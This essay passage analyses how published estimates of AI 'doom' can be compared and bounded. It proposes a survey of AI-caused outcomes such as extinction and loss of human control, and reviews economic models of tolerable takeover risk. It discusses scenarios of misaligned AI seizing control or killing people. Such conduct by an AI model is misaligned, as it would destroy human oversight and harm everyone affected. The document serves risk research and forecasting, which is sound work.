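The word "mostly" also makes the product uncertain. If Shlegeris would put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 15%, the product is about 5%, and at 35% it is about 12%. Greenblatt later raised the estimate for industrial expansion, which would take the chance of extinction after a takeover to around a third and also give a product of about 12%. "Roughly 9%" is a fair summary of what Shlegeris's comment implies, but quoting it as a figure he gave would be inaccurate.

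Christiano's 2023 estimate and Greenblatt's both seem to put deaths after a takeover at 50%, but they measure different quantities. Christiano's 11% out of 22% is a 50% chance that *most* people die, while Greenblatt's 50% is the average *share* of people who die. If every takeover killed 40% of humanity, the chance that most people die would be zero, but the average share would be 40%.

Christiano said his probability of most people dying was fairly close to the share of people he expected to die. So on average he expected takeover to kill about 11% of humanity, while Shlegeris's answer implies about 17.5% (35% × 50%). The difference is small given how rough both men's numbers are. The dates also differ, because Shlegeris's ten years began in 2026 and Christiano's begin with powerful AI. Greenblatt's notes don't set a separate deadline for the average death toll, and the reader who had questioned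 Shlegeris asked for one.

### Setting limits when parts are missing

People usually give only one number, so subtraction is impossible, but that number still limits what their estimate for extinction alone could be. Suppose someone answers 25% to the Summit question about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their estimate for extinction alone could be anything from 0% (if the whole 25% is disempowerment) to 25% (if all of it is extinction). Someone else who gives extinction a 10% chance by the same date may therefore agree with them completely, but someone who gives it a 30% chance must disagree.

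Three rules cover most cases:

- An outcome cannot be more likely than a broader outcome that includes it.
- An event cannot be more likely by an early date than by a later one.
- The chance that at least one of two events happens is no lower than the larger of their probabilities, and no higher than their sum.

In symbols, the third rule is

max(P(*A*), P(*B*)) ≤ P(*A* or *B*) ≤ P(*A*) + P(*B*).

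In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance of takeover and a 20% chance of most people dying. From these two figures alone, we could work out only that he put the chance of at least one happening between 22% and 42%. He also said how much the two overlapped, so we can calculate that it was 31%.

These rules can reveal real disagreements. Hubinger puts extinction within a decade at more than 10%, which means he must also put extinction or disempowerment before 2100 at more than 10%. The lowest answer to the Summit survey was 5%. However they would divide that answer, whoever gave it must put extinction within the decade at 5% or less. They therefore disagree with Hubinger, unless something changed their mind between February and September.

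A low p(doom) is often more informative about extinction than a high one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, put the danger below 0.01% in 2024. Nearly everyone counts extinction as doom, so we can infer that he thought it extremely unlikely without knowing what else he included. A p(doom) of 50% doesn't tell us whether extinction has a 50% chance or a 1% chance. (The inference fails for anyone who counts AI successors as survival.)

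The limits apply only when one outcome contains the other, which is easy to assume wrongly. For example, Shlegeris's 20% for being unable to live normally within a year is neither an upper nor a lower limit on his probability of takeover within that year. A bloodless takeover that didn't disrupt daily life would not count towards the 20%, while a war started by misaligned AI would count even if no AI ended up in power.

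Conditional figures leave an especially wide range of possible overall risks. Christiano's 50% estimate for a takeover within three years applies only if developers build as fast as they can. If he thought there was a 30% chance of that, those cases would contribute 15 percentage points to the overall risk. The other 70% of cases could add anything from 0 to 35 points, assuming that going slower would not make a takeover more likely, so the total would lie between 15% and 50%. Christiano did say that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" with realistic policies, which rules out the bottom of the range but does not give a number.

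Conditional figures are still useful, because they show how much a person thinks our actions matter. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky objects to bare p(doom) figures partly because "you want action-conditional doom".

Survey medians cannot be added or subtracted like one person's probabilities. Suppose three people give extinction 0%, 5% and 30%, and disempowerment without extinction 30%, 5% and 0%. Both medians are 5%, so they add up to 10%. But the three people's totals are 30%, 10% and 30%, so the median total is 30%. The median for extinction is still at most the median for extinction or disempowerment, because the same is true of each person's probabilities.

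### Borrowing someone else's conditional probability

We could multiply Shlegeris's 35% by Greenblatt's 25% because Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt. Without that statement, the product would not represent what either of them believed.

Combining two people's estimates can produce a figure far from what either believes. One critic of Greenblatt's notes expected about 89% of people to die if AI took over. Multiplying this by Christiano's 22% probability of takeover suggests that takeover would kill about 20% of humanity on average. But Christiano's own figure was about 11%, and the critic's was about 33%, because the critic thought takeover was more likely than Christiano did.

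A conditional probability depends on how likely a person thinks each kind of case is. Suppose Emil and Farah agree that a sudden takeover would have a 60% chance of killing everyone, and a slow one a 10% chance. Emil thinks there is a 40% chance of takeover and that four in five takeovers would be slow. Farah thinks there is only a 10% chance of takeover, but that four in five would be sudden. Emil's probability that everyone dies, given a takeover, is therefore 20%, and Farah's is 50%.

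| | Chance of takeover | Chance that everyone dies, given takeover | Chance of takeover in which everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 40% | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% | 8% |
| Farah | 10% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% | 5% |
| Emil's takeover figure with Farah's conditional | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The mixed figure is more than twice Emil's estimate and four times Farah's. Combining Farah's takeover figure with Emil's conditional would give 2%, which is lower than either estimate.

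The word "takeover" can mean different things in the two factors. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment might use it for futures that Greenblatt's definition excludes, and those futures could be much less deadly.

Forecasters may still borrow a conditional probability if they think it is right. A forecaster who trusts Christiano's 22% for takeover and Greenblatt's 25% for its consequences can multiply them to get 5.5%, but should present the result as their own estimate.

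### Lists and averages

Several websites list famous people's p(doom) figures side by side. One well-known list has about 40 names, with figures from 0% to 99.999999%. Averaging them, as one might average several forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, can mislead because the people listed may define doom differently.

The figures on the list can't be meaningfully averaged like forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, because they don't all estimate the probability of the same event. Hubinger's "more than 10%" and the upper end of Amodei's range, 25%, cover different outcomes, and the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving's 50% applies only if someone creates superintelligence. If Hubinger's figure is treated as exactly 10%, the average of the three is about 28%, which doesn't estimate the probability of any event. Taking the median instead doesn't solve this problem.

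Some entries on the list are not estimates. For example, the list gives Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a range of 10% to 90%. In the 2022 essay it cites, he was criticizing overconfidence about a scenario where very powerful AI arrived soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to put the odds of takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. Using the midpoint of his range would misrepresent this criticism as a forecast of 50%.

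Dates also complicate comparisons. The list gives May 2025 as the date for the 5% to 50% estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, but the interview it cites appeared in 2011. May 2025 seems to be when an editor looked up the estimate. Christiano's entry is the 50% from the 2023 podcast, with a note that it covers any irreversible failure and that takeover and extinction are each about 20%. If an editor replaced it with his latest figure, about 10% for takeover within a year, the average for the whole list would fall by about one percentage point even though he had become more alarmed.

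Averages also depend on who is on the list, which includes only people who gave a number in public that somebody thought worth recording. A list with more podcast guests who study AI risk would have a higher average, and one with more investors might have a lower one. Readers can still use the list to find the original statements, then split and compare those.

### When a comparison is sound

Two published figures are easiest to compare when they come from people who answered the same detailed question, as the worried and sceptical groups did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study.

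A person's own figures can also show a change of mind if the question stays nearly the same. In September 2026 Christiano gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of human control within one year, and in November he put the chance of takeover within one year at "more like 10% than 1%". Neither figure was conditional on what developers would do. The November phrase is loose, and loss of control may not be exactly the same as takeover, but the two figures are still much better evidence than any comparison with 2023 that he had become more worried.

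Sometimes one expert comments directly on another's number. The day after Hubinger's warning, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Both men were talking about extinction, so comparing their figures doesn't require a moral judgment about what else counts as doom. Hinton's quoted words do not include a deadline, so he may have been thinking of a longer period than Hubinger's ten years.

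People who use different definitions still certainly disagree if the limits their figures imply do not overlap. If LeCun's figure of under 0.01% covers extinction at any date, it contradicts Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for extinction by 2036, whatever else either figure covers.

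## Writing a question that keeps beliefs and values apart

Most of the work in comparing published figures is breaking each total into the probabilities of separate outcomes. A survey can avoid this work by asking respondents how likely each outcome is. Readers can then decide which outcomes count as doom and add up their probabilities.

Survey organizers first list possible outcomes, described without moral terms, so that exactly one of them can happen. They also specify the deadline and the cause. Respondents give a probability for each outcome and then mark the ones they consider catastrophic. The organizers publish both sets of answers.

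### Building the list

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki separate three outcomes that a first draft of the question could use: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, which they define as losing "meaningful influence" over civilization's future. They do not estimate how likely any of these is. They separate them because each needs its own argument, and evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not evidence that it could kill everyone.

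They also point out that the endpoints can overlap. This is harmless in an analysis of causes, but it makes survey answers ambiguous. If a respondent gives the three endpoints probabilities of 5%, 10% and 12%, the chance that at least one happens could be anywhere from 12% to 27%.

Asking about combinations removes the overlap. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, but the questions about collapse and disempowerment no longer matter if everyone is dead. That leaves five outcomes: extinction, collapse alone, disempowerment alone, collapse with disempowerment, and none of these. Without "none of these", respondents who expect a good future would have nowhere to put most of their probability.

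Some of the wording also needs replacing, because "meaningful" is evaluative. A descriptive alternative is to ask whether people could shut down the AI systems that run the economy and the armed forces.

Respondents should also give their probabilities before they see the question about values, so that how bad they think an outcome would be doesn't affect how likely they find it. The organizers should publish each person's full answers, anonymously if necessary, because readers can't add the median probabilities of separate outcomes to get the median for those outcomes combined.

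### A specimen

The questionnaire below has seven outcomes. Its numerical cut-offs come from the Forecasting Research Institute's studies. The instructions might read:

> How likely is each of these to describe the world on 31 December 2100? Your answers must add up to 100%. Treat AI as the cause of something if it would probably not have happened had AI stopped improving in 2026. Include harm from people who misuse AI. Do not assume that anyone builds AGI, and allow for whatever laws and safety measures you expect.

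| | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A | AI has reduced humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, and B does not apply |
| B | AI has reduced humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, and there are at least a million conscious AI systems, most of which experience more happiness than suffering |
| C | At least 5,000 people are alive, they could not shut down the AI systems that run most of the economy and the armed forces, and their average life satisfaction is below 4 out of 10 |
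| D | As C, but average life satisfaction is 4 or higher, and AI has killed more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period |
| E | As D, but AI has not killed that many people |
| F | At least 5,000 people are alive and could shut down any such AI systems, but AI has killed more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period |
| G | Anything else, including disasters that AI did not cause |

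In the second part, respondents say which outcomes they would call a catastrophe and why, and whether any of their answers depend on details missing from the list. If G contains anything they would call a catastrophe, they describe it and give it a share of G's probability.

The table scores invented questionnaire answers from two people, Goran and Hana, under three inclusion rules. The rule "Nobody fares well" suits someone who cares only about how well the world's inhabitants are living in 2100 and who would accept happy AI successors or a comfortable life without control.

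| Outcome | Goran | Hana | Human extinction | Nobody fares well | Extinction, mass death or lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 2% | doom | doom | doom |
| B | 1% | 8% | doom | not doom | doom |
| C | 3% | 1% | not doom | doom | doom |
| D | 2% | 3% | not doom | not doom | doom |
| E | 6% | 26% | not doom | not doom | doom |
| F | 4% | 2% | not doom | not doom | doom |
| G | 78% | 58% | not doom | not doom | not doom |
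| **Goran's p(doom)** | | | **7%** | **9%** | **22%** |
| **Hana's p(doom)** | | | **10%** | **3%** | **42%** |

Which of them is more worried depends on the rule. Suppose each is asked which outcomes they personally consider catastrophes. Goran marks everything except E and G, and Hana marks only A, C, D and F. His personal p(doom) is then 16% and hers is 8%. A newspaper that printed only those totals would report that Goran was twice as worried. Yet Hana assigns a higher probability than he does to human extinction, and more than four times his probability to a comfortable life under AI that nobody can shut down.

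### What a descriptive list still assumes

Greaves asks whether existential catastrophe should have a purely descriptive definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested to her that it might help, partly because some scientific settings discourage moral language. She is not convinced, because researchers could keep the moral concept, use it to pick out the events most worth studying, such as a lock-in involving AI, and then analyse those events in descriptive terms. A list of outcomes works in much the same way. Survey writers choose the outcomes out of moral concern, but respondents can estimate each probability without sharing that concern.

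Greaves also thinks neither a descriptive nor an evaluative definition is clearly better for discussion between people who disagree about values. If the definition is descriptive, they agree on which events count as catastrophes but argue about how bad those events would be. An evaluative definition has them argue about which events qualify instead, since they all agree that a catastrophe would be terrible. The descriptive definition does have an advantage in a survey, because respondents can estimate an event's probability without first deciding how bad it is.

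Greaves does see one benefit in adding descriptive content, because it focuses attention on the cases that matter most in practice. But it also narrows the concept. The words a writer chooses to pick out the important cases depend on the writer's moral views and expectations about the world. Someone with different views may find that the wording leaves out much of what worried them, as one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study did.

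The specimen has the same weakness. G includes both a thriving democracy and a dictator who rules the world through obedient AI. B includes both AI systems that killed everyone and AI systems that outlived a humanity that stopped having children. No row mentions animals. A person who worries mainly about AI takeover could easily write such a list without noticing any of this, which is a good reason to have people with different moral outlooks write it together.

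The deadline also narrows the concept. Nobody in 2100 could check whether a loss was permanent, so the specimen question covers only the state of the world on a single day. If people regained control in 2110, E would still have been the correct answer for 2100. Organizers could add a question about how likely each outcome is to last until 2200, though this would make the survey longer.

### Counting deaths

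Even a death toll, which looks like the least controversial item on the list, involves a value choice. Fischhoff explains this in *Risk*, a guide to disputes over hazardous technologies, with an example from Crouch and Wilson's work on coal mining. Over about thirty years, mines became much safer measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by deaths per employee.

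Suppose that in one year 100,000 miners dig 100 million tons of coal and 200 of them die. Later, with better machines, 50,000 miners dig 150 million tons in a year and 105 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 0.7, while deaths per thousand miners have risen from 2 to 2.1. Crouch and Wilson suggest that deaths per ton is a suitable measure for a country that needs a certain amount of coal, while a union leader may care more about deaths per worker. Both measures are accurate, and the choice between them depends on whose problem we are trying to solve.

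Other measures reflect different value judgments. Counting lost years of life gives more weight to a child's death than to a pensioner's, whereas counting deaths weights them equally. A technology that kills a few people every year can have the same annual average as one that is harmless for centuries and then kills thousands. *Science, Values, & Risk* describes choosing a measure for human deaths as "surprisingly complex and judgmental".

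The specimen's 10% line excludes some very large disasters. In a world of 8 billion people, an AI-designed virus could kill 700 million without counting under D or F. A virus that killed a fifth of humanity evenly over fifty years wouldn't count either, because only 2% would die in any five-year period. A respondent who gave F a probability of 2% might think a disaster just below the line was five times as likely.

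Fischhoff adds that people often settle such questions without noticing, by following the custom of their discipline. He thinks the choice can affect which safety measures get funding and who has political power. Someone who counts only deaths from AI, for example, has little reason to pay for research on keeping people in control.

### Claims that mix facts and values

The statement "AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe" fits the definition of a "mixed" hypothesis that the philosopher Alexandrova gives in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* An empirical hypothesis is mixed if it concerns a cause or a statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgment. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Researchers can collect data on it, but first they have to take a view on what well-being is.

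One response is to make the mixed claim conditional. Alexandrova attributes this approach to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wanted scientists to estimate how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. A psychologist would then say, "If well-being means satisfaction with life, long commutes reduce it." The questionnaire supports similar statements about doom, such as "If only extinction counts, Goran's p(doom) is 7%."

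Alexandrova rejects Nagel's approach as a general policy. She argues that scientists still have to choose which standards to put after the "if", because philosophy and religion offer far more accounts of well-being than anyone could test. This problem matters less for the questionnaire, because readers can mark its seven outcomes in 128 (2⁷) ways using the same seven probabilities, so nobody has to run a new survey for each moral view.

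Her next objection is harder to answer. Researchers make value judgments when they define their subject, and they keep making them in small decisions about method. The 10% line is one such decision, and measuring welfare by life satisfaction is another. Researchers who survey life satisfaction will miss somebody who lives well but complains constantly. If they measure pleasant feelings instead, they will miss a tormented artist who lives well and would not change a thing. The choice of measure can also change the finding. She cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton in which high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

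She also argues that a strict division of labour wastes what scientists know about values. Developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being by studying how institutions affect orphans. Similarly, someone who has spent years studying how people live under rulers they cannot remove may have learned something about how bad that life is. This is a good reason to ask respondents why they count an outcome as a catastrophe and to publish their reasons, so that readers can learn from the experts' values without having to accept them.

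Alexandrova names two dangers in mixed claims. In "imposition", researchers build in values that the people they study have good reason to reject. In "inattention", they fail to notice that they have made a value judgment. She proposes that researchers guard against both by stating their value presuppositions, checking whether the result still holds when people disagree about them, and consulting the people concerned if it does not.

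If one respondent gives a higher probability than another to every outcome from A to F, their p(doom) will be higher under any rule that counts at least one of those outcomes as doom and leaves out G. Goran gives a higher probability to A, C and F, while Hana gives a higher probability to B, D and E, so anyone who calls one of them more worried about doom has to say which rule they are using.

Alexandrova gives the example of Britain's Office for National Statistics, which consulted the public between 2010 and 2012 on what a measure of national well-being should include. The resulting measure combined subjective items, such as happiness and a sense of meaning, with objective ones, such as life expectancy. She would go further and bring together scholars, the researchers who do the measuring, officials who use the results, and a representative sample of the people affected. She admits that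 such meetings would be expensive and might achieve little. AI affects everyone alive, so a representative sample would be even harder to assemble. But a few panels in different countries could at least identify outcomes that the experts left off the list.

### How climate scientists handled "dangerous"

The United Nations climate convention, in force since 1994, aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". "Dangerous" raises the same difficulty as "doom", and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, had to decide how to handle the word.

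The convention gives some guidance by stating that greenhouse gases should stabilize soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to remain secure and economic development to continue sustainably. A 2004 concept paper, reproduced in a short history by the panel's secretariat (IPCC, 2009), pointed out that these criteria are normative, like the word they were meant to explain. For instance, people disagree about whether "sustainable" means preserving particular species or the capacity to produce things.

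The concept paper recommended that the panel describe the range of possible outcomes and how uncertain they are, without judging which would be acceptable. It treated the probability of an event as a scientific matter and the choice of acceptable risks as a political one. The panel had already taken a step in this direction in 2001 by grouping the evidence under five "reasons for concern". As later worded, these cover unique and threatened systems, extreme weather, the distribution of harm, total damage, and abrupt large-scale changes. Each government can look up the evidence on what it cares about most, such as coral reefs or costs.

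Politicians then made the value judgment when the leaders of the 25 European Union countries agreed in 2005 that warming should not exceed 2°C above pre-industrial levels. The panel's volume on mitigation, IPCC (2007), cites this as an example of governments using their reading of the science to define an acceptable level.

The division of labour was never complete. The same volume describes an expert group that in the late 1980s named 2°C as an upper limit, and scientists who wrote in 2006 that more than 1°C of warming since 2000 would be "dangerous". The panel's volume on impacts, IPCC (2007), acknowledges that deciding which vulnerabilities are "key" involves value judgments. It says analysts should give a "traceable account" of their assumptions, which is close to Alexandrova's advice to state them.

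Keeping the headings roughly the same has made the panel's assessments easier to compare. According to the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*, the sixth assessment found that all five risks become high or very high at lower levels of warming than scientists had previously thought. Readers can attribute most of that change to new evidence because the categories had hardly changed. A survey that repeated the same seven outcomes every year would allow similar comparisons. However, "high" is partly a judgment about how much harm is a lot, so the panel's conclusions still depend partly on values.

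The climate precedent only partly supports this procedure. Climate scientists can draw on temperature records and physical models, while most probabilities about AI catastrophe are personal judgments. Governments had also signed a climate convention and met regularly, so they could decide what "dangerous" should mean. Nobody has that role for p(doom), so the questionnaire leaves the decision to each reader.

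### Long lists and rough guesses

Seven outcomes, each with several conditions, may be too much for a respondent to hold in mind. Fischhoff notes that nobody can interpret the answers to a vague question, but that a fully specified one can be so complex and unfamiliar that people give ill-considered answers. He suggests either breaking the question into simpler parts, which means asking more questions, or helping respondents think it through with discussion groups, other people's perspectives and time to reflect.

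For the specimen, the cost is small. Seven probabilities that add up to 100% contain only six independent numbers, and six simple questions can supply them. Hana might answer as follows:

- The chance that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive is 10%.
- If it does, the chance that happy, conscious AI systems replace them is 80%.
- If it does not, the chance that people cannot shut down the main AI systems is one in three.
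- If they cannot, the chance that average life satisfaction is below 4 is about 3%.
- If it is not that low, the chance that AI has killed more than 10% of humanity is about 10%.
- If people can shut the systems down, the chance that AI has killed that many is about 3%.

Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives her column in the table. For example, B is 10% × 80% = 8%, and C, D and E together are 90% × ⅓ = 30%.

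Lists can also distort answers. Someone with no firm opinion may spread the probability fairly evenly, and an even split over seven rows would put about 86% on A to F. Organizers can test for this by giving half the respondents a version that divides G into several good outcomes. If the total for A to F is much lower in that half, the form's layout is influencing the answers.

A column of exact percentages may also make rough guesses look like measurements, so respondents could give ranges instead. If Goran puts A between 2% and 12% and B between 0% and 3%, his probability of human extinction is between 2% and 15%, as long as his other ranges allow both extremes. That range is wide, but if he gave a single p(doom) of 7%, he would be just as uncertain and readers would not be able to tell.

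### Words with no neutral substitute

A descriptive test for "control" is harder to find. The specimen's test is whether people could shut down the main AI systems, but nobody would know for certain without trying. If shutting them down meant letting half the world starve, it is debatable whether people would be in control. For welfare, an AI could raise average life satisfaction to 9 out of 10 by manipulating or drugging everyone. Many people would call that outcome a nightmare, yet it would fall under E.

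No rewording will remove every problem like this, but organizers can show where the problems remain, which is better than reporting only a number. They can use two tests for the same idea, such as life satisfaction and freedom to leave one's job or home, and report the cases where the tests give different answers. They can also keep a word like "flourishing" and ask respondents what they took it to mean.

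An unclear boundary between two outcomes also affects only some totals. People who disagree about which machines are conscious will divide their probability between A and B differently, but the sum of A and B stays the same. So anyone who counts all human extinction as doom can ignore the dispute. It matters to people who accept happy successors to humanity, but they would have to consider machine consciousness anyway.

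### When people want one number

Few members of the public will read a table of seven outcomes, and journalists will want a headline. A survey's publishers can give them one, as long as it states the outcome and the date. "Goran sees a 7% chance that AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive in 2100" is longer than "Goran's p(doom) is 7%", but much harder to misunderstand.

A headline probability of extinction leaves out the futures that worry some people most, so it helps to give a second figure. Goran puts the probability of the wider group of outcomes, which includes mass death and AI that people cannot shut down, at 22%. The European leaders also reduced a large body of evidence to one number. But they did so openly, and anyone who preferred a different limit could still consult the evidence.

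## Using the figure in a decision

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let companies build AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It might want to know how high p(doom) can be before the risk is no longer worth taking. Growiec and Prettner (2026) try to calculate that limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

### How much risk an economic planner would accept

They imagine a benevolent planner who decides on behalf of humanity. The planner adds up the utility that people get from consumption over all future time, and gives less weight to later years. If AI never takes over, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If it does take over, consumption could grow by 30% a year, but there is a probability *p* that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once. Extinction counts as zero utility from then on. The planner should therefore accept the gamble only if

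(1 − *p*) × W_A > W_0,

where W_A is total utility under a well-aligned AI and W_0 is total utility without a takeover. The highest tolerable risk is 1 − W_0/W_A.

The utility of consuming an amount C is (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ). The parameter θ (theta) measures risk aversion, and a higher θ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. When θ is exactly 1, utility is the logarithm of C. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the limits are:

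| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which they consider realistic. One passage of their paper gives the limit as 0.0028%, but their table and discussion give 0.28%. The limit drops so sharply because utility can grow without bound when θ is 1 but has a ceiling when θ is higher.

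It also depends on how close to that ceiling people already are. The published tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level that gives zero utility, which Growiec and Prettner interpret as the minimum for survival. On that interpretation, someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. At θ = 1.5, such a person already has more than 99% of the highest possible utility, so faster growth can add almost nothing to it. If today's consumption were only 100 times the minimum, the same formula would give a limit of about 6%.

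### Whether the inputs match the model

Growiec and Prettner define doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment", but their welfare calculations treat all of it as extinction, either immediate or delayed. They calculate its probability from four others:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that the AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned from the start, and p₄ the chance that an AI that starts with good goals cannot correct them when circumstances change.

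The best outcome in the model also involves an irreversible AI takeover. The takeover doesn't count against that outcome because the planner's objective includes only human consumption, which is high. Someone who counts every permanent loss of control as doom would instead use p₁p₂, the probability that AI permanently takes over. In an example that Growiec and Prettner chose to match Musk's published figure, the four probabilities are 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their formula then gives a p(doom) of 15%, while p₁p₂ is 80%.

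Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they chose values that roughly reproduce the p(doom) figures on a list of well-known people. The figures on this list, like those on similar lists, cover different outcomes. For example, Amodei's 25% covers a much wider range of outcomes than the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is for extinction. Growiec and Prettner also describe Ord's one in six as a probability of extinction, the same mistake that Cremer and Kemp found in the press.

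The figures also differ in their conditions. The 0.28% limit applies to the risk once AI has taken over, whereas most people on the list were not assuming a takeover. In the example that reproduces the superforecasters' 0.38%, AI has a 2% chance of arriving and taking over, and the chance of doom after a takeover is 19%, about half of it immediate. That 19% is far above the limit, although 0.38% is only slightly above it.

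This affects any comparison of a p(doom) with the 0.28% limit, but not the limit itself, which Growiec and Prettner calculate without using anyone's p(doom). Suppose Ivan thinks that an AI takeover would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, a 20% chance of leaving people rich under an AI that ignores their wishes about everything else, and a 75% chance of going well. He might report a p(doom) of 25%, given a takeover, but this planner would count only the 5%.

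At θ = 1.5, the planner rejects the gamble whether Ivan gives 5% or 25%, since both are far above the 0.28% limit. Both are below the 45% limit at θ = 1, so there the planner accepts it either way. But at the 6% limit, the planner would accept a 5% risk and reject a 25% one, so the decision depends on what Ivan meant by doom.

The case for spending more on safety depends less on the definition. With θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction after a takeover. The planner would still give up about a quarter to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of world consumption, so this planner would want to spend far more even if nine-tenths of what people call doom turned out to be survivable.

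### Whether the death toll should change the plan

Greenblatt argues more broadly in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that, on typical worldviews, your actions shouldn't depend much on whether you expect a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of people, or on whether you think it is 10% or 90% likely to cause extinction. Even if everyone survived, he says, humans would have lost control, and the AI would probably make much worse use of the rest of the universe.

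On the total view, the arithmetic supports him. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, survival under AI is worth 5, and extinction is worth 0. If extinction follows 10% of takeovers, the average takeover destroys 95.5 units. If it follows 90% of them, the average takeover destroys 99.5. Preventing a takeover is only about 4% more valuable in the second case.

For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the change from 25% to 90% raises the expected death toll of a takeover from 2 billion to 7.2 billion. Either would be the worst disaster in history, so this person should want to prevent a takeover in both cases. But prevention becomes 3.6 times as valuable, which could change how much money it should get compared with work on malaria or nuclear war.

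Greenblatt's argument is about whether to prevent takeovers, so it doesn't show that the death toll is irrelevant to measures that would help people survive one. He notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without stopping AI from eventually taking over. The value of those measures depends almost entirely on how many people would otherwise die.

### Different disasters need different measures

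*Taboo P(doom)*, by contrast, argues that AI killing everyone for raw materials and a slow loss of control in which nobody dies could both count towards p(doom), but preventing them would plausibly take different measures. It adds that people who reject the total view might reasonably care more about preventing a permanent tyranny, or suffering on an enormous scale, than about filling the universe with happy people.

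Vaccines and shelters could save people from an AI-designed virus, but would not stop companies and governments from handing their decisions to machines. Making AI systems obey their owners would help prevent a violent takeover, but would not prevent the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen even with obedient AI.

Obedient AI could increase the danger of a human-led lock-in. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship might work harder to ensure that no single person or company controls the most powerful systems. A p(doom) of 20% would give a funder very little guidance on what to pay for if the researcher didn't say which of these disasters it covered.

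### How long to wait

People who agree about the facts can also disagree about how much delay is worth accepting for more safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone now living will die fairly soon.

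His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would give them medicine good enough to raise this to 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Growiec and Prettner also treat doom as extinction, but their limit is 0.28%, so people who agree on a definition can still reach limits that differ by a factor of almost 350. Much of the gap comes from what we would lose in each model. Their planner compares extinction with a humanity that would otherwise last indefinitely and already has nearly everything it could want. Bostrom compares it with 40 more years of life for each person, and those people could live for centuries with superintelligence.

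Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r* per year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

t = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(m₀ + *r*)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if that comes out negative. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the formula recommends launching after about nine years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies. If it starts at 20% and falls at the same rate, the formula recommends launching immediately.

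Bostrom leaves the total view for future work, but a similar calculation is possible. Suppose a successful launch would lead to a billion good years, all equally valuable. Waiting a year gives up a billionth of that future, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. The table uses the same initial risk of 50%, falling by 5% a year.

| What the decision-maker cares about | Best wait | Risk at launch |
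|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 9 years | 32% |
| People now alive, discounting later years at 3% | 15 years | 23% |
| Total view, with no other danger while waiting | About 330 years | About 2 in 100 million |
| Total view, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes until launch | About 64 years | 2% |

The long waits rest on the assumption that safety keeps improving at the same rate for centuries, which is doubtful. The last row also depends on the assumption that a successful superintelligence would remove the other dangers. Still, people who accept every forecast in the table could disagree by decades or centuries about when to launch.

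The definition of doom also matters here. Bostrom uses P(doom) to mean the chance of extinction, and says the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be as high as 100%, since it might not kill everyone. That depends on how long the survivors live. If half of all people died and the rest lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 700 years, much better than the original 40. If the survivors lived only their original 40 years, the average would be 20, and a takeover that was certain to happen would not be worth accepting.

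In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that P(doom) could more generally mean the share of people expected to die. Under that definition, Greenblatt's two death tolls lead to different decisions. Suppose the chance of takeover is 50%, falling by 5% a year, and survivors enjoy the longer lives. Under the formula, the best choice is to launch at once if a takeover kills 25% of people, and to wait about seven years if it kills 90%. Someone with the total view would want to wait far longer in both cases, because a takeover would waste most of the future even if nobody died.

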